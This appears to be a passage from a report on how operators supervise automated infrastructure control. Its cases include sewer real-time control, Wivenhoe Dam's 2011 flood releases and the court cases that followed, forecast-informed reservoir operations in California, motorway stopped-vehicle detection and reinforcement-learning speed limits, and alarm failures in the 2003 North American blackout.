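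Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry rain and sewage in the same pipes. In heavy rain the flow exceeds what the treatment works can take, and the excess spills into a river. Real-time control reduces these spills by adjusting gates and pumps during the storm so that water fills whatever space is free. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2018) includes case studies of Buffalo, which stores storm water in its existing pipes, and Louisville, which uses real-time control as part of a wider plan to reduce overflows.

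A rain forecast gives the controller time to prepare. Suppose a 6,000 m³ storm tank is half full after a shower, and the treatment works can take an extra 1,000 m³ an hour. A storm due in two hours will bring 5,000 m³ more than the works can treat. If the controller starts emptying the tank at once, it frees another 2,000 m³ and the tank can hold all the excess. If it waits for the rain, 2,000 m³ spills into the river.

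A false alarm does little harm in this case. The works treats some water two hours earlier than necessary, and the tank is ready for the next storm. Predicting rain in the wrong place can do more harm. If the controller moves water from an eastern tank to a western one and the storm then hits the west, the sewer may spill more than it would have without a forecast.

Louisville's system relies on sewer measurements, weather forecasts and data analysis, according to *Analytics and Optimization Reduce Sewage Overflows to Protect Community Waterways in Kentucky*. The city developed it with the engineering firm Tetra Tech, partly because money for reducing overflows was limited. Pęczek and Zaborski's *Forecast and Real-Time-Control for the Sewer System of Warsaw, Poland* describes a digital twin, a hydraulic model that runs alongside the real sewers and predicts conditions up to two hours ahead.

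Siemens describes a system it supplied to the German water association Erftverband. Every 15 minutes, the system calculates the inflow from radar data and the German Weather Service's radar forecasts. Every three minutes, it uses the levels in the storm tanks and a six-hour inflow forecast to find the best strategy, and sends new valve and pump settings to the control system.

The system would generate 120 of these strategies in a six-hour storm, too many for operators to approve one at a time. They instead supervise the system through its settings, as operators in Britain do with bulk dispatch. They can lower a tank's maximum level, exclude a faulty gate from the calculation, or lock a gate while a crew is working in the pipe behind it.

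The software also needs a fallback for when individual components fail, and Siemens says its system has one that keeps it running. A sensible design falls back in stages. If the radar forecast stops, the controller can use rain gauges, and if a level sensor fails, it can use the hydraulic model's estimate. If the link to the control room fails, each gate can follow a fixed local rule, such as opening when the water behind it reaches two metres. Operators need to see which stage is active, because a gate on its local rule will not free up storage before a storm that only the central system can predict.

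A city can't measure the benefit of real-time control by comparing one year's overflow with the next. Overflow is only the part of a storm that exceeds the sewer's capacity, so a small change in rainfall can cause a much larger percentage change in overflow. If a storm brings 10,000 m³ and the sewer can handle 8,000 m³, 2,000 m³ overflows. A storm 10% smaller causes only 1,000 m³ of overflow, half as much, with no change in control. To measure the benefit, the city has to run the same storms through a hydraulic model with and without real-time control, and check that the model reproduces the measured levels.

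Even a good comparison of this kind measures the whole system, without separating the effect of the optimizer from that of the people supervising it. Sewer utilities, like water suppliers, do not appear to publish how often operators return gates to local control. The accounts of the Warsaw and Erftverband systems come from people or companies that helped build them, so they are better evidence of how the systems work than of how much they help.

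### Releasing water before the rain

A dam operator who releases water ahead of a forecast flood may lose water that a city needs if the flood doesn't come. If the operator waits and it does come, the reservoir may run out of space, forcing a large release during the flood.

Let p be the probability of a damaging flood, D the damage that an early release would prevent, V the value of the water lost if the rain doesn't come, and B the harm that the release causes in any case, for example by closing low bridges. Releasing early is worthwhile when

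p × D > (1 − p) × V + B.

If p is 10%, D is A$500 million, V is A$20 million and B is A$2 million, the left side is A$50 million and the right side is A$20 million, so the operator should release the water. But nine times out of ten, the flood will not come and the operator will seem to have wasted the water. If a drought follows, the public will notice that loss more readily than the floods that a policy of early release prevents over several decades.

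The calculation also assumes that the release is harmless downstream. This can be wrong at Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River in Queensland. According to the *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2024) from Seqwater, the public authority that owns the dam, water takes 12 to 24 hours to reach Moggill, a suburb where engineers measure the flow towards Brisbane. Wivenhoe and the smaller Somerset Dam upstream control only about half of the river's catchment. If heavy rain falls on the other half while the released water is on its way, that water adds to the flood, and operators can no longer stop it.

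### Wivenhoe Dam in January 2011

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water in the lower 45% of its capacity and keeps the rest free for floods. In January 2011, after the wettest December on record, the lower part was already full. *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material* (Jerrard, 2012), a legal opinion for Queensland's Crime and Misconduct Commission, describes the four strategies in the dam's manual at the time. W1 protected rural bridges, W2 was a transition, and W3 protected urban areas. W4 protected the dam and set no limit on releases. Engineers had to choose a strategy based on lake levels and flows predicted from the best available forecasts of rainfall and streamflow.

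| Time | Lake level | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m., 7 January | 68.26 m | 403 m³/s |
| 8 a.m., 8 January | 68.52 m | 940 m³/s |
| 7 p.m., 9 January | 69.24 m | 1,428 m³/s |
| 8 a.m., 11 January | 73.70 m | 2,753 m³/s |
| 7 p.m., 11 January | 74.97 m | 7,500 m³/s |

The lake rose almost 4.5 m in the 37 hours before the engineers switched to W4. Water flowing over the top could destroy Wivenhoe, which is mainly a rockfill dam. If the lake had reached 75.7 m, the first of three embankment sections designed to wash away would have done so, releasing an uncontrolled flow of about 2,000 m³/s. By the evening of 11 January the engineers had little choice but to open the gates, although they knew this would flood parts of Brisbane.

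Whether the engineers should have released more water earlier depends largely on the forecasts. They told the inquiry that they rarely considered predicted rain when choosing a strategy, because they thought the forecasts were almost always unreliable. They had some reason to think so, since five forecasts for the catchments between 8 and 11 January were too low by an average of 225%. This must be a percentage of the forecast, which means that about 325 mm fell for every 100 mm predicted.

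However, a plan that ignores forecasts in effect assumes that no more rain will fall. A forecast of 100 mm was far too low, but it was closer than zero to the actual 325 mm. Observations also had gaps. The lake itself had no rain gauges, and the senior engineer estimated that 610 mm fell on it within nine hours on 11 January. But Seqwater argued in its own report on the flood that the forecasts were too low to justify larger releases than the engineers made.

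The official inquiry found that the engineers breached the manual on 8 and 9 January. Seqwater reported that they had moved to W3 at 8 a.m. on 8 January, but the inquiry concluded that they did so only on the evening of 9 January and that Seqwater's account was a later reconstruction. W3 does not appear in the flood log or the situation reports written at the time. The log recorded gate movements adequately, but nobody could reliably tell from it what the engineers were trying to achieve.

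The manual made this harder. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Wivenhoe Dam (Australia, 2011)*, a peer-reviewed case study, points out that the manual's flowchart and text gave conflicting rules for W2. The flowchart allowed W2 as long as flows downstream stayed below 3,500 and 4,000 m³/s. The text, four pages later, limited releases to the natural peak flows, which were then 530 and 770 m³/s. The dam was already releasing 940 m³/s, so an engineer who followed the text would have had to close gates while the lake was rising.

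The Crime and Misconduct Commission cleared the engineers in August 2012. A consultant to the inquiry judged that they had reduced the flood almost as much as possible, although larger releases on the afternoon of 9 January might have been justified in hindsight. The two dams appear to have lowered the flood in Brisbane by 1.5 to 3 m. Even if the engineers broke the manual's rules, their result may have been hard to improve without trusting an uncertain forecast.

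### The 2019 judgment and the 2021 appeal

About 6,870 people and businesses sued Seqwater, the state of Queensland and SunWater, a state-owned company that supplied flood management services. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court of New South Wales found all three liable for the engineers' negligence. The manual required the engineers to use rainfall forecasts, and the judge found that they had not. He described this and other breaches as systemic failures to apply a manual the engineers had drafted themselves, not as reasonable mistakes made under pressure.

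The court found that releases from Wivenhoe made up between 39% and 51% of the peak flow at Moggill. Much of that water would have come down the river anyway, so the finding does not mean that the dam made the flood worse. The legal question was whether competent engineers would have reduced the peak further. The judge accepted three simulations of how they could have done it, and found that the lead plaintiff's sports shop would have stayed dry in the one that started releases earliest.

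The court assigned 50% of the liability to Seqwater, 30% to SunWater and 20% to the state. SunWater and the state settled for A$440 million. Seqwater appealed and won in September 2021, and in April 2022 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to the legal journal Hearsay.

Much of the appeal concerned how strictly a court should judge a public authority. The trial judge had asked whether a reasonable engineer would have taken more care. The appeal court held that Queensland law makes a public authority much harder to hold liable, and that Seqwater was liable only if its approach "fell outside the range of reasonably available options". It also read the manual as a practical document for engineers and gave less weight to its exact wording. According to Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, a note by the Queensland government's lawyers,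 the court also considered it relevant that Seqwater's engineers had followed the senior engineer's strategy.

The judges also disagreed about how to predict the lake level. The case against Seqwater assumed that engineers had to predict the level as if they would release no more water. This gives a higher prediction, so engineers would have to move to a higher strategy sooner. Maurice Blackburn, the plaintiff's law firm, reports that the appeal court rejected this assumption because it could make engineers act to prevent urban flooding when none was likely.

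The court rejected Seqwater's separate ground of appeal about weather forecasts, so the appeal is poor support for the view that engineers may ignore a forecast. The court decided that the engineers' conduct was not unreasonable enough to make a public authority liable, which leaves open whether a different operator would have done better.

### Wivenhoe's rules today

After the flood, the inquiry recommended that Seqwater consider how much discretion its engineers should have and when they could release water based on a forecast. Seqwater responded by restricting both the engineers' discretion and forecast-based releases. The recommendation appears in a database kept by the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, a research centre.

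The current manual forbids engineers to lower the lake below its full supply level because of forecast rain. They must calculate each release plan from rain that has already fallen. They may use forecasts for other judgements, such as whether to staff the flood centre or whether the rain is nearly over. The manual describes forecasts as fairly reliable for this last purpose, since it is easier to predict that little or no rain will fall than how much will. The forecasts come from the Australian weather bureau's physical models of the atmosphere.

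Engineers still exercise judgement within these rules. They compare gauge readings with what staff at the dam can see, and can ask off-shift colleagues about difficult decisions. But the senior engineer normally needs authorisation from the head of the responsible government department to depart from the procedures. Seqwater is also protected from civil liability if its staff follow the procedures honestly and without negligence. This gives staff a strong reason to keep to the manual even when a forecast suggests a better option.

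If the flood centre loses contact with the dam, the dam supervisor first tries landline, mobile and satellite phones, radio, email, the other dams and the police. If all of these fail, the supervisor opens the gates according to a table based only on the lake level. For example, the table gives a release of 820 m³/s at 70 m and 1,930 m³/s at 72 m. Moving from the first release to the second takes 18 gate movements at least ten minutes apart, or about three hours. Like the fixed rule for a sewer gate, the table is safe and simple but can't take account of a flood on another part of the river.

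The minister for water can still decide to make room for floodwater early. Before the summer of 2022–23, the minister ordered Seqwater to lower Wivenhoe from 90% to 80% of its full supply until the end of February. This moved the decision from engineers during a storm to a politician weeks or months earlier. The politician can weigh drought against flood publicly, but knows much less about the coming weather.

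The minister's order would have made room for about 117,000 megalitres, or ten per cent of Wivenhoe's full supply. In the flood of February 2022, the lake rose from 58.7% to 183.9% of full supply in about three days, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Queensland, 22 February*. That is an increase of almost 1.5 million megalitres, about twelve times that amount. Early release can't prevent a flood of this size, but it can still help when the flood space is nearly full, because a little extra room may let engineers delay a release until the downstream peak has passed.

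Some engineers think the ban goes too far. *The optimisation study of the operation of Wivenhoe Dam*, a critique of the revised rules, compares the 2009 manual with a later revision and recommends restoring the principles of risk management. One way to do so would be a partial release that grows with the probability of heavy rain. But engineers would then have to assign probabilities to forecasts that Seqwater considers too unreliable for calculating a release, and defend those probabilities in court after a bad result.

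### Keeping extra water in California

Operators at Lake Mendocino, a much smaller reservoir north of San Francisco, follow forecasts with less risk to the water supply. The US Army Corps of Engineers controls releases for flood protection, and the local agency Sonoma Water manages the water supply. Under the old rules, operators had to keep a fixed amount of space empty in winter. After a storm, they would release water to restore that space even if the next two weeks looked dry, which could leave the reservoir short of water at the start of summer.

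Forecast-informed reservoir operations (FIRO) let operators keep some of this water when no large storm is forecast and release it when one approaches. Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues (2019) presented an early method in *Ensemble Flow Forecasts for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*. It uses an ensemble, a set of varied forecasts like those that Open Climate Fix tested for solar power. If the flood space would overfill in 5 of 50 forecasts, the estimated risk is 10%, and operators can release enough water to lower the risk to an agreed limit.

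Russian River Flood Control's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* describes the Corps' draft rule for permanent use, which is simpler and uses a single five-day streamflow forecast from the National Weather Service. Such forecasts rely mainly on models of rain, soil and rivers. Operators may store up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million m³), or 10% of the lake's capacity, in the flood space. The Corps' operators retain full control, and the forecast never obliges them to keep the water.

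FIRO works at Lake Mendocino partly because a mistaken storm warning does little harm. If operators release the extra water and the storm doesn't arrive, they lose only water that the old rules would have made them release anyway. At Wivenhoe, acting on a false alarm would have drained part of the city's normal supply. A storm that the forecast fails to predict is the more dangerous error at Lake Mendocino, but the limit on extra storage contains that risk. Operators could release all 11,650 acre-feet of extra water in five days if outflow exceeded inflow by an average of 33 m³/s.

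The Corps tested the procedures under temporary permissions from 2019 before making them permanent. The new manual, signed on 22 October 2025, changed the dam's flood rules for the first time in its 66-year history, according to Sonoma Water's *Officials commemorate revised water control manual for Lake Mendocino* (2025).

In April 2026, the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. The Water Education Foundation's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) quotes a Sonoma Water engineer who said it would have held less than 68,000 without FIRO. The gain of more than 16,000 acre-feet, or about 20 million m³, came in a year with much less rain than 2025. It rests on an estimate of what the lake would have held under the old rules, and it is larger than the 11,650 acre-feet in the draft proposal, so it can't be a direct measure of that allowance alone. The water lasted into the dry season, and the lake still held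 81,301 acre-feet on 15 June, according to Russian River Flood Control's *Russian River Weekly Update 6/15/26* (2026).

These results are good evidence that FIRO saves water but weaker evidence that it is as safe in a flood. A dam may face only one dangerous flood in ten or twenty years, whereas power grid analysts can compare thousands of similar decisions. Engineers therefore have to test the rules on past and simulated storms, and the reliability of those tests depends on how well the simulated forecasts reproduce the errors of real ones.

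FIRO is still an exception in the United States. Nearby Lake Sonoma uses it under a temporary permission, according to *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* by CW3E, a research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The Corps changed its national regulation in 2016 to let operators use forecasts for planning, but it still tells them to base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable. In July, Talbot and Yeates (2026) presented the Corps' national screening of dams for the method in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*. Dams that can safely release their extra water within the period a good forecast covers are the natural candidates. The method would be much harder to use at a dam like Wivenhoe, which doesn't control half the catchment and whose water takes up to a day to reach the city.

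## Supervising automatic detection and speed control on roads

Traffic operators usually have much less time than dam operators. A car that breaks down in a motorway lane is in danger at once, and a long queue can build up behind it within minutes. Detection software reports a possible incident, and the operator checks it on camera. Other software may propose a response plan, such as a diversion with new traffic-light timings, which the operator can accept, change or refuse. Some speed limits change automatically while the operator watches.

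Many errors are easier to see on roads than in power grids. A camera can show within seconds that a lane is clear, whereas a grid operator may never learn that a dispatch was needlessly expensive. Most actions on roads are also easy to reverse. An operator can clear a mistaken warning from a sign, but a dam operator can't take back released water. However, a crash that a better warning would have prevented can't be undone. Signs also work only if drivers obey them, and drivers who see too many false warnings may ignore the real ones.

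### Stopped vehicles on England's motorways

Some English motorways have no hard shoulder, the emergency lane at the side of the road. A driver whose car breaks down may have to stop among moving traffic if they can't reach an emergency area. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, uses radar to detect stopped vehicles on them.

The *First Annual Assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*, which the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), issued in December 2022, describes what happens after a stopped vehicle is detected. Signs ahead of the vehicle automatically show "report of obstruction". The operator acknowledges the alert, finds the vehicle on camera and classifies the stop as being in a live lane, an emergency area or elsewhere. The operator then sets further signs and signals, and sends traffic officers if necessary. The operator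 also decides whether to close a lane with a red X, which is more disruptive than the automatic warning.

In early tests, the radar detected only 67.5% of stopped vehicles, and about 75% of its alerts were false. For every 100 vehicles that stopped, operators would have received about 68 true alerts and 200 false ones, and no alert for the other 32. Few passing vehicles stop, so even a small error rate per vehicle can make most alerts false.

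Operators also missed National Highways' target of classifying 95% of alerts within 90 seconds. From April to August 2022, they classified fewer than 70% in that time. The company said bursts of hundreds of alerts had overwhelmed them. Operators in the West Midlands told ORR that the new camera controls responded slowly. IBI Group's *Stationary Vehicle Detection System (SVD) Monitoring* (2016), an evaluation of an earlier trial, had warned that the benefits depended on staff having the resources to react in time. It also proposed formal procedures and a separate alarm sound for stopped vehicles.

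ORR considered the slow classification less critical than the radar's faults because it did not directly affect the system's safety benefits. This is true of the warning sign, which appears regardless, but the red X cannot appear until the operator has checked the alert. If a vehicle comes along the blocked lane every four seconds, 22 will approach the stopped car in the 90 seconds the operator is allowed.

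### Results after the software fix

National Highways had changed the software by June 2023, partly to filter out repeated alerts about cars stopped in queues. The table combines the first results with those in ORR's second (2023) and fourth (2026) annual assessments of safety performance on the strategic road network.

| Measure | Target | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles detected | At least 80% | 67.5% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
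| Alerts that were false | Under 15% | 75% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Average time to alert | 20 seconds | 47.6 s | 12.2 s | 12.9 s | 16.2 s |

The fall in the share of false alerts from 75% to 6% does not reliably measure the improvement, because National Highways also changed its test method. In 2023 it excluded 3,286 of 3,850 alerts (85%), mostly because no camera had been pointing at the right place when the alert began. If only a fifth of the excluded alerts were false, the system would have missed its 15% target.

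The company had a reason to leave them out. On one motorway, more than half of the verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds, so when a camera turns to a lane and shows it empty, a stopped vehicle may already have driven off. Operators have the same difficulty, and may come to distrust the radar even when its detections were correct.

The software fix helped. National Highways tested three stretches of motorway before and after the fix, and all three measures improved under both the old and new methods. ORR staff who visited a control room also saw far fewer false alerts than a year earlier.

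The 2025 tests covered 25 stretches for 24 hours each and included 926 stops in total. The radar detected 786 of them, 88% of these within 20 seconds, so about 75% of all stopped vehicles produced an alert within 20 seconds. The system still met its targets for both detection and average time. Local results varied more, and 13 of the 75 were below target. On one stretch of the M1, the radar detected only 76% of stops, but that test included just 29 vehicles, and two more detections would have met the target. The stretch's failure to reach 80% three years in a row is more worrying, though National Highways attributes the earlier failures to separate equipment faults.

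Operators are busy even when most alerts are true. ORR counted 1,719 alarms in data from two control rooms and two 24-hour periods. If both rooms supplied data for both periods, each received an alarm about every three and a half minutes. The signs changed automatically in 97.1% of cases. A fixed rule also suppresses alerts when traffic slows to 40 mph or below, so operators don't have to check every car in a queue.

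Better radar alone may add little safety. National Highways estimated that a system meeting its targets would cut the risk from a vehicle stopped in a live lane by 51.8%, and that raising detection from 80% to 85% would increase the reduction only to 53.1%. Much of the remaining risk probably comes from the time before drivers get a warning or the operator closes the lane. ORR recommended that National Highways repeat the estimate with real operating data.

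ORR's headline figures for 2025 cover the radar and the traffic officers, who took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to arrive that December. They don't include the operators' classification time. Publishing that time again would show whether fewer false alerts have made operators faster, which was one purpose of the fix.

### Accepting a response plan

After a serious crash, operators may have to manage traffic well beyond the blocked lane. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, the control centre can change traffic-light timings on nearby roads to handle diverted vehicles (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, 2025). If software recommends such a plan, approval mode is sensible because the operator may know, for example, that a football match has just ended beside the diversion route or that the police expect to reopen the motorway in ten minutes.

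As with manual takeovers of pumps, the reasons for refusals matter more than their number. If operators refuse ten of 100 plans because the crashes will clear before the diversion takes effect, the software needs a better forecast of how long crashes last. Operators can also accept a plan too late to get its full benefit. If a crash blocks the road for 40 minutes and the operator takes 15 minutes to approve the diversion, the diversion can help for only 25 minutes, but the log still records an accepted plan. A control room therefore also needs to log how long each decision took and how long the road stayed blocked.

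### Speed limits on Interstate 24

Since 8 March 2024, a reinforcement-learning program trained in a traffic simulator has also set speed limits on Interstate 24, using 67 gantries (overhead sign structures) along 17 miles. Every 30 seconds it sets each gantry's limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, based on the speed and density of nearby traffic and the limit it has just set for the next gantry along the road. In training, the program was rewarded for slowing traffic gradually before a queue and for keeping limits high on a clear road. The designers assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply.

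The program makes about 2.2 decisions a second. An operator would have less than half a second to approve each one, so fixed rules do most of the checking.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Limits may fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next | If the next gantry shows 30, this one can show no more than 40 |
| Limits must stay close to the actual traffic speed | The program chooses 70 in dense traffic moving at 43 mph, and the sign shows 50 |
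| No sign may exceed the local maximum | The program chooses 70 where the maximum is 55, and the sign shows 55 |
| No single gantry may show a higher limit than those on both sides | 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

The first rule removes forbidden options before the program chooses, and the other three can replace its choice afterwards. The control centre's own software then checks the limits again before it posts them. Operators monitor the road, record incidents and can lower the maximum for roadworks.

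Zhang and colleagues report that the program's choice was kept up to 98% of the time. This figure excludes gantries with a maximum speed limit below 70 mph.

| Share of choices that stood | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, whole day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, whole day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Most of the replacements in the first row are harmless. The same program controls every gantry and was not trained for lower maximums, so in light traffic it keeps choosing 70 mph where the maximum is 55 or 65. In the eastbound peak, though, the rules replaced 13.5% of choices even on the 70 mph gantries, mostly to match the actual traffic speed. The program therefore depends on the rules most when the road is busy. The rules also have more influence than the table shows, because it doesn't count the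 options that the first rule removed in advance.

Fixed rules can catch only the errors that engineers anticipated. The speed-matching rule also relies on the same kind of roadside radar data as the program, so a plausible but wrong reading could cause errors in both. A human check is useful there because an operator with a camera has a separate source of information, though the operator can't check every decision.

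### Warnings and crashes

Zhang and colleagues tested the program's warnings with separate cameras that track individual vehicles on about four miles of the road. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the program posted the lowest limit in time in 88.6% of the cases in which a driver was about to meet traffic slower than 30 mph. The older rule-based algorithm, which ran alongside without controlling the signs, would have done so in 74.4%. Both gave false warnings less than 2% of the time. When the researchers judged the program by its own radar data, its success rate appeared to be 98%, so testing a tool on the data it already uses can be misleading.

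The program also responded to unexpected congestion faster than the older algorithm, taking less than a minute on average instead of just over two. The control centre's database recorded such events more than nine minutes after they began, though operators may have noticed some of them before making an entry. Some staff now treat an unusual drop in the speed limit as an alarm and turn nearby cameras to look for a crash.

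The evidence on crashes is much weaker. The abstract reports a 26% reduction, but the detailed results compare the year before automatic speed limits began in June 2023 with the year after:

| Crashes per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When limits were, or would have been, reduced | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |

Crashes fell by 14% when the system was lowering limits and rose by 12% at other times. The 26% appears to be the sum of these two figures. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The 14% fall, from about 221 crashes in a year to 190, could plausibly be due to chance. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, a drop less likely to be due to chance. But the older algorithm controlled the signs for most of the second year, so none of these figures measures the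 benefit of the learned program.

The program was still running in March 2025. Its developers had tested 16 software releases by December 2024. They run each new version on live traffic data for about a month without letting it control the signs, then test it with the control centre's software. Much of the human checking therefore happens before a version goes into service, when engineers have time to examine its behaviour.

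### A fault that operators couldn't see

In England, a fault in enforcing automatic speed limits went uncorrected for years. *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue* (2026), which sets out the scope of a government investigation, describes an occasional slight delay between 154 cameras and the variable speed signs. As a result, the cameras recorded some drivers as speeding after the limit had changed.

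This happened about 2,650 times in four years, among roughly 6 million camera activations. That is about one in 2,300, so an operator could have checked hundreds of cases without finding an error. The fault lay in the timing between the sign and the camera, so each could appear to work.

National Highways reported the problem to the government in September 2025, after someone challenged a speeding offence on the M5, according to a ministerial statement quoted in *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026). The investigation found ten missed opportunities to deal with it (Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*). In November 2026 the Home Office revoked its approval of the cameras, so in effect they could no longer be used to catch speeding drivers (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined*). No operator could have compared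 the sign and camera logs by eye, but an automatic comparison could have flagged every offence recorded close to a change of limit.

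## Setting alarms that operators can act on

An automatic check is useful only if its warning reaches someone who can act on it. Control rooms use alarms because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once. Operators come to rely on these alarms and may take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy, whose alarm software had stopped working almost two hours earlier. The times below come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). A line "trips" when protective equipment disconnects it.

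| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls |
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line trips and reconnects, with no alarm at FirstEnergy |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility, AEP, telephones to ask about the trip |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled software moves to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line trips |
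| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line trips |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton trips for good |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the system is not updating |
| 16:05 | The Sammis-Star line trips, and failures spread beyond Ohio |

The alarm software had stalled while processing a single event. Most of the control system still worked, so FirstEnergy continued to receive valid measurements and could switch equipment. If operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the displays by hand, though slowly, but the system had no alarm to warn them that the alarm software had failed.

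The charts and screens also showed signs of the failure. After both servers failed, the charts kept scrolling while their pens repeated the last valid measurement, and no operator appears to have noticed the flat lines. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. When AEP called again at 15:19 to confirm the earlier trip, a FirstEnergy operator answered that there was no problem because no alarm had come in. Operators showed automation bias by treating the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong, and this led them to discount callers who had better information.

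FirstEnergy's IT staff received automatic pages about the failed servers but didn't tell the operators. After the restart, their diagnostics showed every process running, including the alarm software, which was frozen. They would have found the fault if they had asked an operator whether alarms were arriving.

MISO, which oversaw reliability across the region, had working alarms but still missed the trips. Its alarms showed which circuit breaker (a large switch) had opened, but operators had to look up which line it belonged to. They discovered the loss of Harding-Chamberlin when they reviewed the log that evening.

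NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* warns against blaming the alarm software alone. Overgrown trees caused all three line faults between 15:05 and 15:41, when each line was loaded below its emergency limit. FirstEnergy also did not regularly simulate what the next failure would do.

Still, the task force's simulations indicate that disconnecting 500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service. A working alarm at 15:05 would have given operators 36 minutes to do it. It is less certain that they would have disconnected customers in time, since they had never faced a major disturbance and had no simulator training.

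### A monitor for the alarm system

NERC now requires a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* applies this rule to reliability coordinators, organisations that oversee a wide area, as MISO did in 2003. A companion standard, TOP-010-1(i), covers companies that run transmission grids or balance supply and demand. WECC's copy of the British Columbia version, *TOP-010-1*, has almost identical wording.

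NERC (2015) traces the project behind these standards to outstanding recommendations from the 2003 blackout and a 2011 outage in the American Southwest. Both standards became enforceable on 1 April 2018, more than 14 years after the 2003 blackout (Coyne, 2018, *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement*). These versions appear to be still in force. Certrec, a compliance firm, listed TOP-010-1(i) as mandatory in October 2025. New Brunswick's energy regulator shows no successor to either standard in its list, which includes approvals from August 2026 (NBEUB, *Reliability Standards*).

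IRO-018-1(i) sets no time limit for the notification and doesn't require the monitor to run on separate equipment. At FirstEnergy, the backup server failed 13 minutes after the main one, so a monitor on those servers might have failed with them.

A safer design has a separate computer send a test alarm every minute and check that it reaches the operator's screen. If two tests in a row fail, a buzzer with its own power supply sounds in the control room. With this design, FirstEnergy's operators would have known of the failure by about 14:17, 48 minutes before they lost the Harding-Chamberlin line. The test would also have exposed the failed restart, because it checks that an alarm arrives, not just that the software is running.

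### How many alarms an operator can handle

The best-known guidance on alarm rates comes from the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 rates the average number of alarms per operator in normal operation:

| Average rate | Assessment |
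|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

ISA-18.2 gives similar figures, with about 150 alarms a day acceptable and about 300 the most an operator can manage. Both guides treat more than ten alarms in ten minutes as too many for one operator, and this rate is the usual definition of an alarm flood. The flood is commonly considered over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 recommends that floods take up less than 1% of the time, or about 1.7 hours a week.

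These limits make sense given how long a response takes. If an operator needs two minutes to read an alarm, check it and act, one alarm every five minutes takes up 40% of their time, and one every two minutes takes up all of it. Eleven alarms in ten minutes require 22 minutes of work, so the operator falls behind even if they do nothing else.

A control room can meet the target average of 150 alarms a day and still have an alarm flood. If it receives 100 alarms in ten minutes and 40 over the rest of the day, its operators are overwhelmed when they most need the alarms. The limits are also rules of thumb based largely on experience in process plants. A storm can disconnect dozens of lines on a power grid within minutes, so a grid company may not be able to keep the number of events below the limit, but it can control how many separate alarms each event produces.

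### Deciding whether a signal deserves an alarm

ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that requires a timely response. An engineer who proposes an alarm should therefore first write down what the operator will do when it sounds. If the operator only needs to be aware of the condition, the signal belongs on a display or in a log.

The operator must also have enough time. Suppose the well under a sewage pumping station overflows at 4 m, and in a storm the level rises 0.1 m a minute once the pumps stop. The operator needs 25 minutes to notice the alarm, check it and start a standby generator remotely. The alarm must then sound no higher than

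overflow level − rate of rise × response time = 4 − 0.1 × 25 = 1.5 m.

But if ordinary rain often raises the level to 2 m, an alarm at 1.5 m will sound on many wet days when the pumps are working, and operators will learn to ignore it. An alarm for loss of pump power would be better, because it would sound rarely and at the start of the problem. If the only remedy is a technician an hour's drive away, no level alarm can be early enough, since without pumps even an empty well overflows after 40 minutes, so the generator has to start automatically.

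An alarm's priority should depend on how much harm the operator can prevent and how soon they must act. ISA-18.2 suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If half of all alarms have high priority, the label no longer helps an operator choose which to read first.

Each alarm needs someone on shift who must respond to it and an engineer who keeps its setting up to date. FirstEnergy's server alerts reached the IT staff, but no formal procedure required them to warn the control room. The engineer also fixes alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. If an alarm is set to start at 2 m, a water level that hovers around that height can set it off dozens of times in an hour. The engineer can prevent this by having the alarm clear only when the level falls to 1.8 m.

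### Missed and missing alarms at Thames Water

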